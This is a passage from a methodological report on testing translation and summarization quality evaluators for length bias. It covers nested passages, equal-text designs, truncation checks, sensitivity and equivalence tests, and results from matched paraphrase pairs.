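$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4\sigma$$

This causes a fall only if $\sigma$ grows with length, as it should when the evaluator estimates a total. If misjudgments in different segments are independent, the standard deviation for five segments is $\sqrt{5}$ (about 2.2) times that for one. If $\sigma$ is 1 penalty point for a single segment, the average score then falls by 2.0 points from one segment to five. If all the misjudgments within a passage go in the same direction, it falls by 6.4 points. Noise could account for many of the measured falls, depending on how large and how consistent the misjudgments are.

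If this explanation is right, adding clean segments should lower the score less when the passage already contains an error. A passage with a major error has a true penalty of 5, far enough from the limit that most of the noise can cancel out. With independent misjudgments and the same $\sigma$, the average score should fall by almost nothing after a major error, by 1.6 points after a minor error, and by 2.0 points after none.

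This roughly matches what Zhang and colleagues found for MetricX-24 QE when they inserted errors. They say the change is smaller after a major error because such an error is a strong signal that outweighs the effect of length. The limit of the scale is a simpler explanation, but it doesn't account for the fine-tuned LLM judge, which showed no consistent pattern.

Switching to a density would reverse the effect of noise rather than remove it. Averaging over five segments makes an evaluator's estimate less noisy because independent misjudgments partly cancel. With $\sigma$ at 1, a clean passage would score about 0.9 points higher at five segments than at one.

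### What a fixed threshold does to long clean texts

Whatever makes the scores fall, a single cut-off rejects a larger share of clean long texts than of clean short ones. In the noise example with independent misjudgments, a cut-off of 92 would reject about 2% of clean single segments and 19% of clean five-segment passages. Filtering training data this way discards good long examples, so the test is useful even if the lower scores are rational.

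It is less clear whether the developer should correct for this. When a calibrated evaluator gives texts a 5% probability of containing an error, 5% of them do, whatever their length, so a single cut-off limits the risk equally for short and long texts. Relaxing the cut-off for long texts would keep more of the error-free ones but also admit riskier ones. That may be worthwhile for a developer who is short of long training data and can tolerate a few more errors, but it would be a poor choice for a publisher who wants to skip human checks.

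Gladkoff and colleagues recommend a limit on the total penalty that varies with length, following their logarithmic curve. In their worked example, the limit would be about 0.5 penalty points at 50 words and 2 at 250, which correspond to cut-offs of 98 and 92. This 6-point difference is only coincidentally similar to the fall in MetricX-24 QE's scores, because the curve describes how many real errors people accept. Gladkoff and colleagues also advise against using the curve below 250 words, where chance has too much influence on the result. A more lenient limit can't distinguish false errors from real ones, so at 250 words it would also pass a translation with two real minor errors.

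## Which controls separate length from what changes with it?

A five-segment passage differs from its opening segment in more than length. It includes material from later in the document, has more sentences and four places where segments meet, and is more likely to exceed an evaluator's input limit. Any of these differences can change the score, even when the text has no errors and length itself doesn't affect the score.

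### An unusual first segment

Testers who use nested passages measure every change in score against the document's first segment. In a news article, that segment is often a headline, which is short and leaves little room for errors, so it may score higher than ordinary text. Suppose an evaluator gives a flawless headline 99 and every other flawless segment 95, and scores a longer text as the average of its segments. Length itself has no effect on this evaluator, but its scores for the five nested passages are 99, 97, 96.3, 96 and 95.8, a fall of 3.2 points. If the headline scored lower than the other segments, the passage scores would rise instead, which could hide a real length bias.

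The shared baseline also makes a falling curve look more convincing than it is. Each later point is a score minus the same first score, so one odd opening segment moves them all in the same direction.

Removing headlines and starting passages at different places both help separate length from what changes with it. From a ten-segment document, a tester could build a series of passages up to five segments long starting at segment 1, another starting at segment 2, and so on up to segment 6, then average the results across the series. But the single segments would come only from the first six, while the five-segment passages would extend to the tenth.

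Raunak and colleagues' sliding windows have a similar problem when they overlap. If a three-sentence window moves through a five-sentence document one sentence at a time, the middle sentence appears in three windows, while the first and last sentences each appear in only one. With single-sentence windows, every sentence counts equally. Changing the window size therefore also changes how much each sentence contributes to the average.

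### The same text at every length

A better design would use exactly the same text at every length. Domhan and Zhu came close by giving judges the same flawed translations in segments, documents and groups of documents. The design proposed below does this with verified segments, but it is not an established test.

Take four consecutive verified segments, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. Score them as four singles, as two pairs, and as one whole, then average the scores at each length:

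$$S_1 = \frac{M(a)+M(b)+M(c)+M(d)}{4}$$

$$S_2 = \frac{M(ab)+M(cd)}{2}, \qquad S_4 = M(abcd)$$

For a length-invariant evaluator, the three averages should be equal across many documents. Here is an invented example in which $a$ is a headline.

| Input | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Four singles | 99, 95, 96, 94 | 96 |
| Two pairs | 94, 92 | 93 |
| One whole | 90 | 90 |

Scores for nested passages from this document would fall 9 points, from 99 to 90. The equal-text comparison gives a fall of 6. The other 3 points come from the headline, which scored higher than the average segment. For the evaluator that averages segment scores, the equal-text comparison would correctly give a fall of zero.

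Every word appears once at each length, so differences in topic, difficulty and position cancel out. The same seven scores also provide the additive baseline if the tester adds the penalties for the singles instead of averaging the scores.

The segments still have to be free of errors. If one minor error remained in each segment, an evaluator that correctly added up penalties would deduct an average of 1 point from the single segments, 2 from the pairs and 4 from the whole.

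Splitting the text also removes context. A segment such as "She left early" may look wrong on its own if the translation depends on who "she" is. These false errors would lower the scores of single segments and hide part of any real drop in score when the segments are joined, so the tester should choose segments that make sense alone.

With an LLM judge, the tester can also deal with missing context by putting the full text in every prompt and asking for a score for one, two or all four segments, much as focus sentence prompting does for single sentences. The judge then always reads the same amount of text. If the scores still fall as the number of segments grows, the cause is the amount of text it scores rather than the amount it reads.

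Four segments divide evenly into singles and pairs. Eight would add another length and require 15 scores per document instead of seven. If a document has leftover segments, the tester should drop them at every length so that the singles, pairs and whole all cover the same text.

### Natural and artificial joins

The equal-text design doesn't remove the effect of the joins. The singles have no joins, each pair has one, and the whole has three. An evaluator might lower its score because of an abrupt transition, or because the tester put a space between two Chinese sentences, where none belongs.

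To separate the effect of length from the effects of what changes with it, the tester can build three kinds of passage with the same number of segments. Consecutive passages keep the original order, shuffled passages rearrange the segments of one document, and cross-document passages combine segments from several. In all three, the source segments and their translations appear in the same order, so the translation still matches its source.

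Cross-document passages can use the same segments as the other passages. With four documents of four segments each, the tester takes segment 1 from the first document, segment 2 from the second, segment 3 from the third and segment 4 from the fourth. The next passage starts with segment 1 of the second document and continues in the same way, wrapping around to the first document for segment 4. After four passages, each of the 16 segments has appeared once, in its original position.

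If scores fall equally far for consecutive, shuffled and cross-document passages, abrupt transitions probably aren't the cause. A larger fall for shuffled than for consecutive passages suggests that order matters, and a still larger fall for cross-document passages suggests that the evaluator reacts to changes of topic.

Only the consecutive passages can serve as the main test, because moving a segment can make its translation wrong. "Where is it?" is translated into German as *Wo ist er?* if "it" is a hat. If that segment is moved to follow one that mentions a car, *er* becomes an error, because *Auto* ("car") is neuter.

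Evaluators seem to react little when a document mixes translations from several systems. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* found that such documents scored nearly the same as coherent ones. But the mixed documents kept the source text in its original order, so the experiment doesn't show how evaluators react to a sudden change of topic.

For LLM judges that mark errors, the tester can also check whether the false errors cluster near the joins. The same study did this for errors marked by human annotators, counting those in the first or last fifth of a segment. If errors were spread evenly, 40% would fall there. The actual share was about 50% in coherent documents (50.1%), mixed documents (50.0%) and isolated segments (50.3%) alike. A cluster near the edges is therefore evidence that the joins caused the false errors only if it is larger than the cluster in the same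 segments scored alone.

### Sentences and tokens

Nested passages gain sentences and tokens together, so a falling curve can't show which of the two causes the drop. Dahan and colleagues' test suggests that sentence count can matter on its own, since CometKiwi scored split sentences lower.

The tester can separate the two by choosing verified passages with different sentence lengths. The table shows the number of tokens in four kinds of passage.

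| Sentences | 15 tokens per sentence | 30 tokens per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60 | 120 |
| 8 | 120 | 240 |

Two of these kinds of passage have 120 tokens but different numbers of sentences. Comparing them shows the effect of sentence count, and comparing the passages within a row shows the effect of token count. But long sentences are often harder to translate and judge, so the passages should be similar in genre and vocabulary.

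To measure the effect of the join, a tester could compare one long segment with two short ones joined to the same length. The WMT24 texts are suitable for this comparison because the organisers did not split them into sentences. *Preliminary WMT24 Ranking of General MT Systems and LLMs* (2024) reports that the test sets have about 1,000 segments and 32,000 words per language pair, or about 32 words per segment, and that many segments contain several sentences.

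Token counts also depend on the language and the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. *Lost in Compression* (2026), a study of tools that shorten prompts, counted tokens in 300 passages available in ten languages. With the tokenizer of XLM-R, which CometKiwi also uses, the other languages needed between 0.97 and 1.25 times as many tokens as English. With Qwen2.5's tokenizer, Hindi needed up to 4.45 times as many. Adding a Hindi segment may therefore lengthen the input much more for a Qwen judge than for CometKiwi. The number of English source words is a better unit for comparing languages and evaluators, as long as the tester also reports each evaluator's token count.

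### Input and output limits

A score can also fall because the software has cut off the end of the input. Severe cuts are easy to spot. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, xCOMET-XXL, which reads at most 512 tokens, scored whole documents at about 0.16, compared with its usual 0.5 to 0.9 for segments. A milder cut, such as a missing last sentence in the longest passages, is more likely to mislead because it produces the same gradual fall that the test is meant to detect.

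Zhang and colleagues used their 500-token filter to rule this out, but they don't specify which text they counted. They must have counted the translation, alone or together with the English source, because the number of documents left after filtering differs between languages even though the source is the same for all of them.

Zhang and colleagues' length filter may have counted only the translation, or the source and translation together. This makes no difference for MetricX-24, because its 512-token limit applies to each separately. But CometKiwi reads both as one input of at most 512 tokens. If the filter counted only the translation, a passage with 450 tokens of translation and 400 of source would have passed, and CometKiwi would have lost 338 of the 850 tokens. Cut-off text could then explain part of the fall in CometKiwi's scores. If the filter counted both together, this is much less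 of a concern.

The filter also kept different documents for different languages, which makes the falls harder to compare across languages. Using only the documents that pass in all ten languages would fix this, but it would leave at most 37, the number that passed for Hindi.

*Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (2026), a study of models that make a decision after reading their input once, describes a simple way to avoid truncating inputs. The user counts tokens with the model's own tokenizer, adds the fixed parts of the input, and sets the limit above the longest inputs that matter. In normal use, the user also tracks the share of inputs that exceed the limit. The study advises against relying on the model's confidence to reveal truncation. In a length test, no input should exceed any evaluator's limit. A quick additional check is to replace the last sentence of the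 translation with nonsense. If the score doesn't change at all, the evaluator may not have read that sentence.

Newer metrics can accept much longer inputs. Gemma 3, the model behind MetricX-25, handles up to 128,000 tokens, according to *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*. A tester can therefore use longer passages, but a metric may behave differently on inputs longer than those in its training data, even if they fit within its token limit.

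According to Google's *MetricX-24 (XXL)* model card, the released models change any penalty below 0 to 0 and any above 25 to 25. Running the model without this step would show how much the limit at 0 contributes to the fall on flawless text. Some of the fall could remain even without the limit, because a model trained on penalties of zero or more may rarely predict negative ones.

The model card also describes extra training examples that Google added after the 2024 competition to reduce the bias against long translations. Two models called MetricX-24 can therefore give different results on this test, so testers should report which version they used.

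### Why a pass needs a sensitivity check

An evaluator that gives every text the same score passes the joined-passage test. A pass therefore means little unless the evaluator also gives bad translations lower scores than good ones of the same length.

Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMetrics*, provide two measures that fit this purpose. Their system builds evaluators for new tasks, such as travel planning, from a small number of human ratings. To test these evaluators, they had a language model make some outputs worse, and changed others in ways that should preserve quality, such as rephrasing or reordering. Sensitivity is the share of cases in which the worse version gets a lower score than the original:

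$$\text{Sensitivity} = \frac{\text{number of cases with } w_i < o_i}{N}$$

Here $o_i$ is the score of the original in case $i$, $w_i$ is the score of the worse version, and $N$ is the number of cases. Stability measures how little the score changes when quality stays the same, with scores on a scale from 0 to 1. If $v_i$ is the score of the same-quality version, the formula is:

$$\text{Stability} = 1 - \frac{|o_1 - v_1| + |o_2 - v_2| + \dots + |o_N - v_N|}{N}$$

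An evaluator that always returns 100 has a perfect stability of 1 and a sensitivity of 0. Random scores would give a sensitivity of about 50%. Ryan and colleagues measured sensitivities between 81.0% and 97.8%, depending on the task.

In a length test, the average score of the singles can serve as the original score, and the score of the whole as the score of the same-quality version. Stability alone isn't enough to detect a length bias, so the tester also needs the average change with its sign. For example, stability is 0.94 whether every document loses 6 points or half lose 6 and the other half gain 6, but the average bias is 6 points in the first case and zero in the second.

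Sensitivity also leaves out the size of the difference. An evaluator that deducts a hundredth of a point for a major error scores as well as one that deducts 20 points. At each length $l$, the tester should therefore also report the average gap between the clean passage and its damaged copy:

$$G(l) = \mathbb{E}_l\left[M(\text{clean}) - M(\text{damaged})\right]$$

If the score follows the total penalty, the gap should be about 4 points for a minor error and 20 for a major one at every length. If it follows error density, the gap should be inversely proportional to length.

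*DEMETR* (2022) shows how to build a broad set of damaged translations. It pairs each translation with an altered copy and sorts the alterations by type and severity. The alterations include replacing a word with its antonym, leaving a word untranslated, and removing the subject of a sentence. It also includes unrelated and empty translations as lower bounds. A length test should include both at every length, since an evaluator that gives a high score to a long but unrelated translation is unusable even if its scores are stable.

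A good overall result can hide types of error that an evaluator detects less reliably. *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (2026) reports that CometKiwi scored the correct translation higher in 1,748 of 1,850 English–Greek pairs, or 94.49%. The rate was 99.33% for omissions and errors of negation, but 89.33% for wrong numbers and 82.67% for errors of tense and aspect. These rates don't show whether CometKiwi would still detect the same errors in longer passages, so a tester would have to measure them again at each length.

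### Inserting errors into nested passages

When Zhang and colleagues inserted errors into their nested passages, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro add one of four kinds of error to the first segment:

- **Major accuracy:** a mistranslation, omission or addition that changes a key piece of information in a sentence that is still grammatical.
- **Major fluency:** a mistake in grammar, spelling or punctuation that makes the text hard to read but still understandable.
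- **Minor accuracy:** a slightly wrong word or a small omission that barely affects the meaning.
- **Minor fluency:** a small language mistake that doesn't disturb the reader.

Zhang and colleagues prompted Gemini to insert only one error and to keep the length about the same. Without the length instruction, an omission could have shortened the translation and mixed the effect of the error with that of length. They don't report a human check of the inserted errors, so some may have been milder or more severe than intended.

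MetricX-24 QE's scores changed less with length after a major error but about as much as usual after a minor one, while the fine-tuned Gemini 2.0 judge showed no consistent pattern. For both evaluators, fluency errors affected how scores changed with length less than accuracy errors did. Zhang and colleagues consider this unsurprising, because metrics are generally more sensitive to accuracy errors and human raters disagree more about fluency.

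The result for minor errors has two possible explanations. MetricX may have deducted points for the error and then lowered its score further as the text grew, or it may have failed to detect the error and scored the passage as if it were clean. The change in score from the first passage to the fifth would be the same in both cases, so only the difference in score between each passage and its clean copy can distinguish the two explanations.

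The error was also always in the first segment. An evaluator that pays most attention to the beginning of a text would do well here but might miss errors near the end. Moving the error through the passage would detect this. In the equal-text design, an error in $b$ gives three comparisons, pairing $b$, $ab$ and $abcd$ with their clean copies. Repeating this with errors in $a$, $c$ and $d$ covers every position.

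### Counting documents instead of translations

Zhang and colleagues' 472 cases come from 54 to 59 English documents, since Japanese alone has 54 and the 2024 test set has only 59 that are not speech transcripts. Each document appears in eight or nine languages on average.

If one English document has an odd headline or a confusing passage, it may affect the scores in all of these languages, so the cases are not independent. A standard formula gives the number of independent cases that would carry the same information:

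$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of cases, $m$ is the average number of languages per document, and $\rho$ measures how similar a document's results are across languages, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Nobody has published $\rho$ for this test, so the table shows what different values would mean for the 80.1% of cases in which MetricX's score fell, assuming 54 documents.

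| $\rho$ | Effective number of cases | 95% interval for the share that fell |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 472 | 76–84% |
| 0.3 | 142 | 74–87% |
| 1 | 54 | 69–91% |

Even in the worst case, the share is well above 50%, so the repeated documents don't overturn the result. They matter more for small effects and for claims that an evaluator has no bias.

The tester can account for the repetition by resampling whole documents. They draw English documents at random, with replacement, until the sample has as many as the original set, and keep all translations of each document together. They then calculate the average change, and repeat the process thousands of times to see how much the average varies. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* used this method for its system rankings, with 10,000 draws from 23 source documents, because resampling segments would have made the results look too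 certain.

### Showing that there is no effect

A small or noisy test can miss a real effect, yet testers often treat a slope that is not statistically significant as evidence of invariance. MetricX scores fell by about 6 points on average, and 80% of them fell. If the changes follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation between documents is about 7 points. If a tester measured an average fall of 1.5 points on 50 documents with the same variation, the result would not differ significantly from zero, but the 90% interval would run from a rise of 0.2 points to a fall of 3.2. The true effect could be almost as large as the penalty for a minor error.

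An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The tester chooses a margin in advance, which is the largest change that would not matter. The evaluator passes only if the whole 90% interval lies within that margin of zero. With a margin of 2 points, the evaluator in the example would neither pass nor be shown to be biased, so the tester would need more documents.

A significant effect can also be small enough to fall within a study's margin. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, human scores for isolated segments and for the same segments in mixed documents differed by 1.09 points out of 100, with an interval from 0.52 to 1.65. The interval excludes zero but is well within the study's margin of 3 points.

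The choice of margin can decide the result. The study gives a margin of 0.5 for MetricX's 25-point scale, or 2 points out of 100, but lists a margin of 3, or 12 points out of 100, for MetricX on whole documents. The interval there runs from −1.29 to 0.02, so MetricX passes with a margin of 3 but would fail with 0.5. xCOMET-XXL also passed on whole documents, although its input was cut off and it gave everything very low scores. An equivalence test therefore needs a sensitivity check as well.

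A reasonable margin for a length test on a 100-point scale would be 2 points, or half a minor error. A developer who filters training data could instead choose the largest drop in score that would not make the filter discard too many good long texts. With a standard deviation of 7 points, the test would need about 105 documents to give an unbiased evaluator an 80% chance of passing with a 2-point margin, and about 47 with a 3-point margin. WMT24 has too few documents in a single language for the 2-point margin. Adding languages helps less than adding documents, because the translations come from the same source texts.

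### A short checklist

- Have annotators check the segments and the joined passages for errors.
- Use the same text at every length, and leave out headlines.
- Compare consecutive passages with shuffled and cross-document ones.
- Vary the number of sentences and the number of tokens separately.
- Count the full input with each evaluator's own tokenizer, and allow no cut-off text.
- Record the exact model version, the prompt and any limits on the score.
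- If a judge's output is unreadable at one length, drop that document at every length.
- Insert errors of several kinds at every position, and report sensitivity and the size of the gap at each length.
- Resample by source document, with all its translations together.
- Set the equivalence margin and the minimum sensitivity before looking at any scores.

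## Does the result carry over to wordier text and other tasks?

Joining segments lengthens both the source and the translation by adding content. But a translation can also be longer because it uses more words for the same content. A German translator could correctly write that the weather has delayed a meeting in five words (*Das Treffen wurde wetterbedingt verschoben*) or in eleven (*Das Treffen wurde wegen des Wetters auf einen späteren Termin verschoben*). An evaluator might lower its scores as a document grows and still score these two sentences equally, so the joined-passage test can't show whether it gives higher scores to shorter wording.

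A preference for short wording matters most in reranking and in reinforcement learning, where developers train a translation system to produce output that an evaluator scores highly. Unlike a penalty for long sources, this preference doesn't cancel out between candidates, because they share a source but can differ in length.

### Pairs that differ in length but not in quality

Zhang and colleagues tested for such a preference with matched paraphrase pairs, two equally good translations of the same source, one longer than the other. They divided the WMT24++ documents into chunks of 200 to 500 tokens, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for five rephrased translations of each with comparable accuracy and fluency, and kept the shortest and the longest. They did this in both directions for all ten languages, using the professional translations as the source when translating into English.

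Picking the two extremes widens the difference in length, but the difference is still small. About 60% of the pairs differ by fewer than 20 tokens, which is at most about a tenth of the length of the shortest chunks. The experiment therefore tests text that is only slightly wordier, whereas nested passages grow to several times their original length.

Instructing Gemini doesn't guarantee that the two versions are equal in quality, so Zhang and colleagues added two checks. They scored both versions with a reference-based MetricX model and kept only pairs with similar scores, allowing differences between 0.1 and 1.0, or at most one minor error. Two annotators per language pair then compared the versions, which reduced the set from 1,851 pairs to 1,759.

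The checks only have to prevent quality from varying systematically with length, so the two versions in a pair can differ slightly in quality. If the shorter version is slightly better as often as the longer one, an unbiased evaluator should still prefer the shorter one about 50% of the time.

### Six evaluators with different preferences

The table shows how often each evaluator gave the shorter version the higher score, with both translation directions combined and each tie counted as half a win. Three of the evaluators are learned metrics, including xCOMET-XL, a smaller version of xCOMET-XXL. The standard errors are calculated from the number of pairs and the share of ties.

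| Evaluator | Type | Usable pairs | Ties | Shorter version preferred | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 QE | learned metric | 1,759 | 0.5% | 54.2% | 1.2 |
| CometKiwi | learned metric | 1,759 | 0.0% | 55.3% | 1.2 |
| xCOMET-XL | learned metric | 1,759 | 0.0% | 53.2% | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LLM judge | 731 | 14.5% | 50.8% | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | LLM judge | 940 | 18.2% | 49.5% | 1.5 |
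| Gemini 2.5 Flash | LLM judge | 1,759 | 11.7% | 41.5% | 1.1 |

The learned metrics lean slightly towards the shorter version, Llama and Qwen show no preference, and Gemini clearly favours the longer version.

Each translation direction has about 880 pairs, which gives a standard error of about 1.7 points, so a result more than about 3.4 points from 50% is unlikely to be due to chance. MetricX-24 QE preferred the shorter version 56.4% of the time for translations out of English, which passes that threshold, and 51.9% of the time for translations into English, which doesn't. Gemini preferred the shorter version 40.6% and 42.2% of the time, both far below 50%.

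These standard errors are somewhat too small because the ten languages share the same English documents. If the true standard errors were twice as large, Gemini's result would still be clearly different from 50%, but the results for xCOMET-XL and MetricX-24 QE would not.

The percentages also don't show how large the score differences are. If the differences follow a normal distribution, a rate of 56.4% means that the average difference is only about a sixth of their standard deviation. Length therefore determines the outcome of few of these comparisons. A small, consistent preference could still do harm in reinforcement learning, because the system being trained can gain a little reward at every step by shortening its output.

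Qwen3-8B's scores fell the most on nested passages, yet it shows no preference for shorter paraphrases. So an evaluator that lowers its scores as correct content accumulates doesn't necessarily favour concise wording.

### Ties and unreadable answers

The LLM judges' results depend on how the tester treats ties. The judges' scores are sums of a few fixed penalties, so two versions often get exactly the same score. MetricX returns a decimal number and rarely produces ties. Counting half a win for each tie gives

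$$\text{preference for shorter} = \frac{\text{wins for shorter} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{\text{pairs}}$$

Counting only outright wins would give 40.4% for Qwen and 43.5% for Llama, wrongly suggesting that both favour longer text. Leaving out ties gives 49.4% and 50.9%, almost the same as counting each tie as half a win. Gemini still shows a preference under either of these methods, at 40.4% without ties.

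Missing answers can also distort the comparison. The judges have to return their error lists in a format that a program can read. Llama did so for about 58% of the translations, Qwen for about 69%, and Gemini for all of them. A pair is usable only if both answers are readable, which left 731 pairs for Llama and 940 for Qwen.

More pairs were usable than the roughly 596 and 829 expected if failures were independent, so the two versions in a pair tend to fail together. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that overall text length is the main cause of failures. The more serious risk is that the longer version fails more often than the shorter one, but they found no significant difference for either judge among pairs with exactly one unreadable answer. The usable pairs are still shorter than average, so the neutral results for Llama and Qwen provide little evidence about the longest chunks.

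### Short text or text of the usual length?

Translations from English usually need more tokens than the original in some languages and fewer in others. A metric could learn the usual ratio and give a lower score to any translation that exceeds it. This would look like a bias toward short text, but it would be a bias toward text of normal length.

To check this, Zhang and colleagues used the human translations in WMT24++ to calculate the average ratio of translation length to source length for each language and direction. They then tested whether evaluators preferred the shorter version more strongly in languages with a higher ratio. Across the six evaluators and two directions, the rank correlations ranged from −0.37 to 0.49, and none was statistically significant. Only one of the 12 ordinary correlations was significant, at 0.69 for CometKiwi on translations into English. With 24 tests,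 about one significant result would be expected by chance.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the data don't support natural expansion as the main explanation. But the test is weak, because with only ten languages a rank correlation has to be about 0.65 to be significant. A more direct check would compare the length of both versions in each pair with that of the human translation. An evaluator that prefers whichever version is closer to that length, even when it is the longer one, favours normal length rather than short text.

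### How the conclusion changed

Early versions of the study concluded more broadly that QE metrics generally favour shorter translations. They tested only MetricX-24 QE and CometKiwi, on about 2,000 pairs whose lengths differed by at least 2.5%. Average preferences for the shorter translation ranged from 55% to 64%. The study described a manual check that the translations were valid, but valid translations can still differ in quality.

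The latest version adds xCOMET-XL, the three LLM judges, the MetricX filter and the two annotators per language pair. It also groups pairs by the number of extra tokens instead of by percentage. The conclusion changed mainly because of the additional evaluators, since both original metrics still lean towards shorter text.

Their preferences weakened, however, especially CometKiwi's. In the early data, it preferred the shorter version in 58% of pairs for translations out of English and 64% for translations into English, compared with 55.3% for both directions combined in the latest data. The stricter checks may have removed pairs in which the shorter version really was better. But the latest data also differs in other ways, such as including pairs that are nearly equal in length, so the checks may not explain the whole change.

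The early results for individual languages made a general preference look doubtful. The table shows how often each metric preferred the shorter version in two sets of pairs.

| Translation | Pairs | MetricX-24 QE | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese into English | 83 | 36.1% | 74.7% |
| Hindi into English | 116 | 75.9% | 42.2% |

Both metrics scored the same pairs, so a difference in quality can't explain why they had opposite preferences. If the shorter Chinese–English translations were better, for example, MetricX was wrong to favour the longer ones. Something other than quality must therefore have affected at least one metric's scores. It wasn't necessarily length, because longer and shorter paraphrases can also differ in vocabulary or sentence structure.

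The early versions also reported that the preference usually grew with the difference in length. For MetricX out of English, the average rose from about 57% for pairs that differed by at least 2.5% to about 60% for pairs that differed by at least 15%. But only 290 pairs met the 15% threshold, including 11 for Spanish, so the rise could be due to chance. For CometKiwi into English, the average instead fell from 64% to about 57%.

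### The weakness of the MetricX filter

The filter that selects pairs of equal quality is a MetricX model, closely related to MetricX-24 QE, one of the evaluators under test. Where the two models make the same mistakes, the filter removes the pairs on which MetricX-24 QE would have shown its strongest preferences. This pulls its result towards 50% and makes it look less biased than an unrelated metric such as CometKiwi.

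The filter may also have a length bias of its own, since scores from the reference-based version of MetricX-24 also fell on nested passages, though less steeply. Suppose it slightly penalises extra words, so that its score $G$ is the quality $q$ minus a small charge $c$ for each token of length $l$:

$$G = q - c\,l$$

If two translations get the same score from this filter, then

$$q_{\text{long}} - q_{\text{short}} = c\,(l_{\text{long}} - l_{\text{short}})$$

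The longer translation has to be slightly better to make up for its length. If each token added 0.01 penalty points, for instance, a translation with 20 extra tokens would have to be better by 0.2 points. An unbiased evaluator would then prefer the longer version more than half the time. This could explain part of Gemini's preference for longer text, and would mean that the learned metrics favour shorter text more than measured. If the filter favours longer paraphrases instead, Gemini's preference for longer text would be stronger than measured, and the learned metrics' preference for shorter text would be weaker.

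The annotators are the main protection against this, but they removed only 5% of the pairs. They may have had little to remove, or they may have missed differences too small for a person to notice but large enough to change an evaluator's choice. A better test would have annotators choose a version even when the two are close, and compare how often each evaluator prefers the longer version with how often people do, instead of with 50%. If people preferred the longer version in 55% of pairs, an evaluator that did the same would show no bias.

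### Summaries and answers

Joined segments and matched paraphrases both rely on the fact that, in translation, the source determines what the text should contain. A summary leaves out most of its source, and an answer contains only what the question calls for. Adding a correct sentence to either one without changing the source or question can make it better or worse.

Whether a change improves a text also depends on the reader. Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026), in *Information Satisfaction*, give the example of a paper on mRNA vaccines. A biomedical researcher may need the details of the methods, while a family doctor may need to know what to tell patients. An accurate sentence about the statistics would improve a summary of the paper for the researcher but might only lengthen it for the doctor.

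The table shows how a good score should respond to several kinds of added text.

| Text | What the tester adds | What the score should do |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | The next source segment and its correct translation | Stay the same |
| Translation | More words for the same content | Stay the same if both versions read equally well |
| Summary | A key finding that was missing | Rise |
| Summary | A true but minor detail | Rise or fall, depending on the reader |
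| Summary | A true sentence about another subject | Fall |
| Answer | A correct sentence that doesn't address the question | Stay the same or fall |

A falling score is therefore much weaker evidence of length bias when the evaluator scores summaries than when it scores translations. For summaries, the tester needs another way to hold quality fixed.

### Summaries of the wrong article

In *Length Does Matter*, Guo and Vosoughi (2023) tested 14 metrics, most of them reference-based, on summaries that three language models had written of news articles, how-to guides and Reddit posts. Long summaries tended to score higher, even when the articles and the reference summaries were of similar length. But a longer summary may cover more of the article, so the higher score could be fair.

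They then shuffled the summaries, so that the metrics compared each one with the reference for a randomly chosen article. This made all the summaries about equally bad, whatever their length. Like the use of verified segments, shuffling holds quality fixed, but near the bottom of the scale instead of at the top.

Most metrics still gave longer summaries higher scores. ROUGE-1, which counts the words a summary shares with the reference, rose by 0.30 to 0.86 points out of 100 for every ten-percentile increase in length, depending on the dataset. A longer text is more likely to contain the same words by chance. BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in context, fell by 0.42 to 1.12 points, which Guo and Vosoughi suggest is because the meaning becomes diluted in a longer text.

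Guo and Vosoughi also corrected the scores by estimating what each summary would have scored at the length of its reference. The correction improved agreement with human ratings of coherence most when it removed only a quarter of the estimated effect of length. This would make sense if longer summaries in the original data are also somewhat better. However, they chose the fraction using the same human ratings they used to measure the improvement.

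### Longer and shorter rewrites

Cachola and colleagues tested newer evaluators with the equivalent of matched paraphrases. They had Llama-3.3-70B rewrite summaries of scientific papers from four collections, with 50 documents from each. They used one prompt to request a version about 50% longer without new information, and another to request a version about 50% shorter without losing any. The scores should stay about the same after either rewrite. They report that almost every metric failed, including most LLM judges.

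Their measure of failure exaggerates the problem. It is mainly the rank correlation between the degree of rewriting and the average score, and a metric passes if the correlation is between −0.2 and 0.2. The published correlations for the two rewriting tests are all −1, 0, 1 or undefined, which suggests that each test compares only the original with a single rewrite. Two points always give a perfect correlation unless they are tied, so a metric that changed from 80.00 to 80.01 would fail as badly as one that changed from 80 to 40.

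Their second measure is more useful because it tests whether the average score changed by less than 5%. BLANC, which estimates how much a summary helps a language model fill in missing words of the source, passes both rewriting tests, although its correlation is 1 in both. Cachola and colleagues used two LLM judges, Llama-3.3-70B and the smaller Prometheus-7B, each with ten kinds of score, such as fluency, relevance and informativeness. Across the two rewriting tests, 28 of the judges' 40 results still fail the 5% limit.

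But these changes don't look like a preference for long or short text. If a judge favoured long summaries, its scores should rise for the longer version and fall for the shorter one. Of the 20 kinds of score, 14 moved in the same direction in both tests, and only one moved in opposite directions. Both judges' scores for coherence, fluency and informativeness went up whether the summary got longer or shorter.

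More likely, the judges preferred the rewritten style. Llama-3.3-70B was judging its own writing, but Prometheus showed the same pattern, so self-preference can't be the only reason. ROUGE fell in both tests because the reference was the original summary, and any rewrite would share fewer words with it, whatever its length.

To separate these effects, the tester could have the same model rewrite each summary at its original length as a control, then compare the longer and shorter versions with that rewrite instead of the original. People would also need to check the content, because a model may drop information when it halves a summary, especially in the collection of one-sentence summaries.

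### More sentences, relevant and irrelevant

Two other tests by Cachola and colleagues provide better evidence on length because they add text in several steps. In one, they appended up to five sentences from unrelated documents to each summary. This should lower scores, but informativeness scores tended to rise, with a rank correlation of 0.85 for Llama and 0.75 for Prometheus. Llama's average informativeness score didn't fall at any of the five steps. Both judges seem to reward added information even when it's irrelevant, although their overall scores fell slightly on balance.

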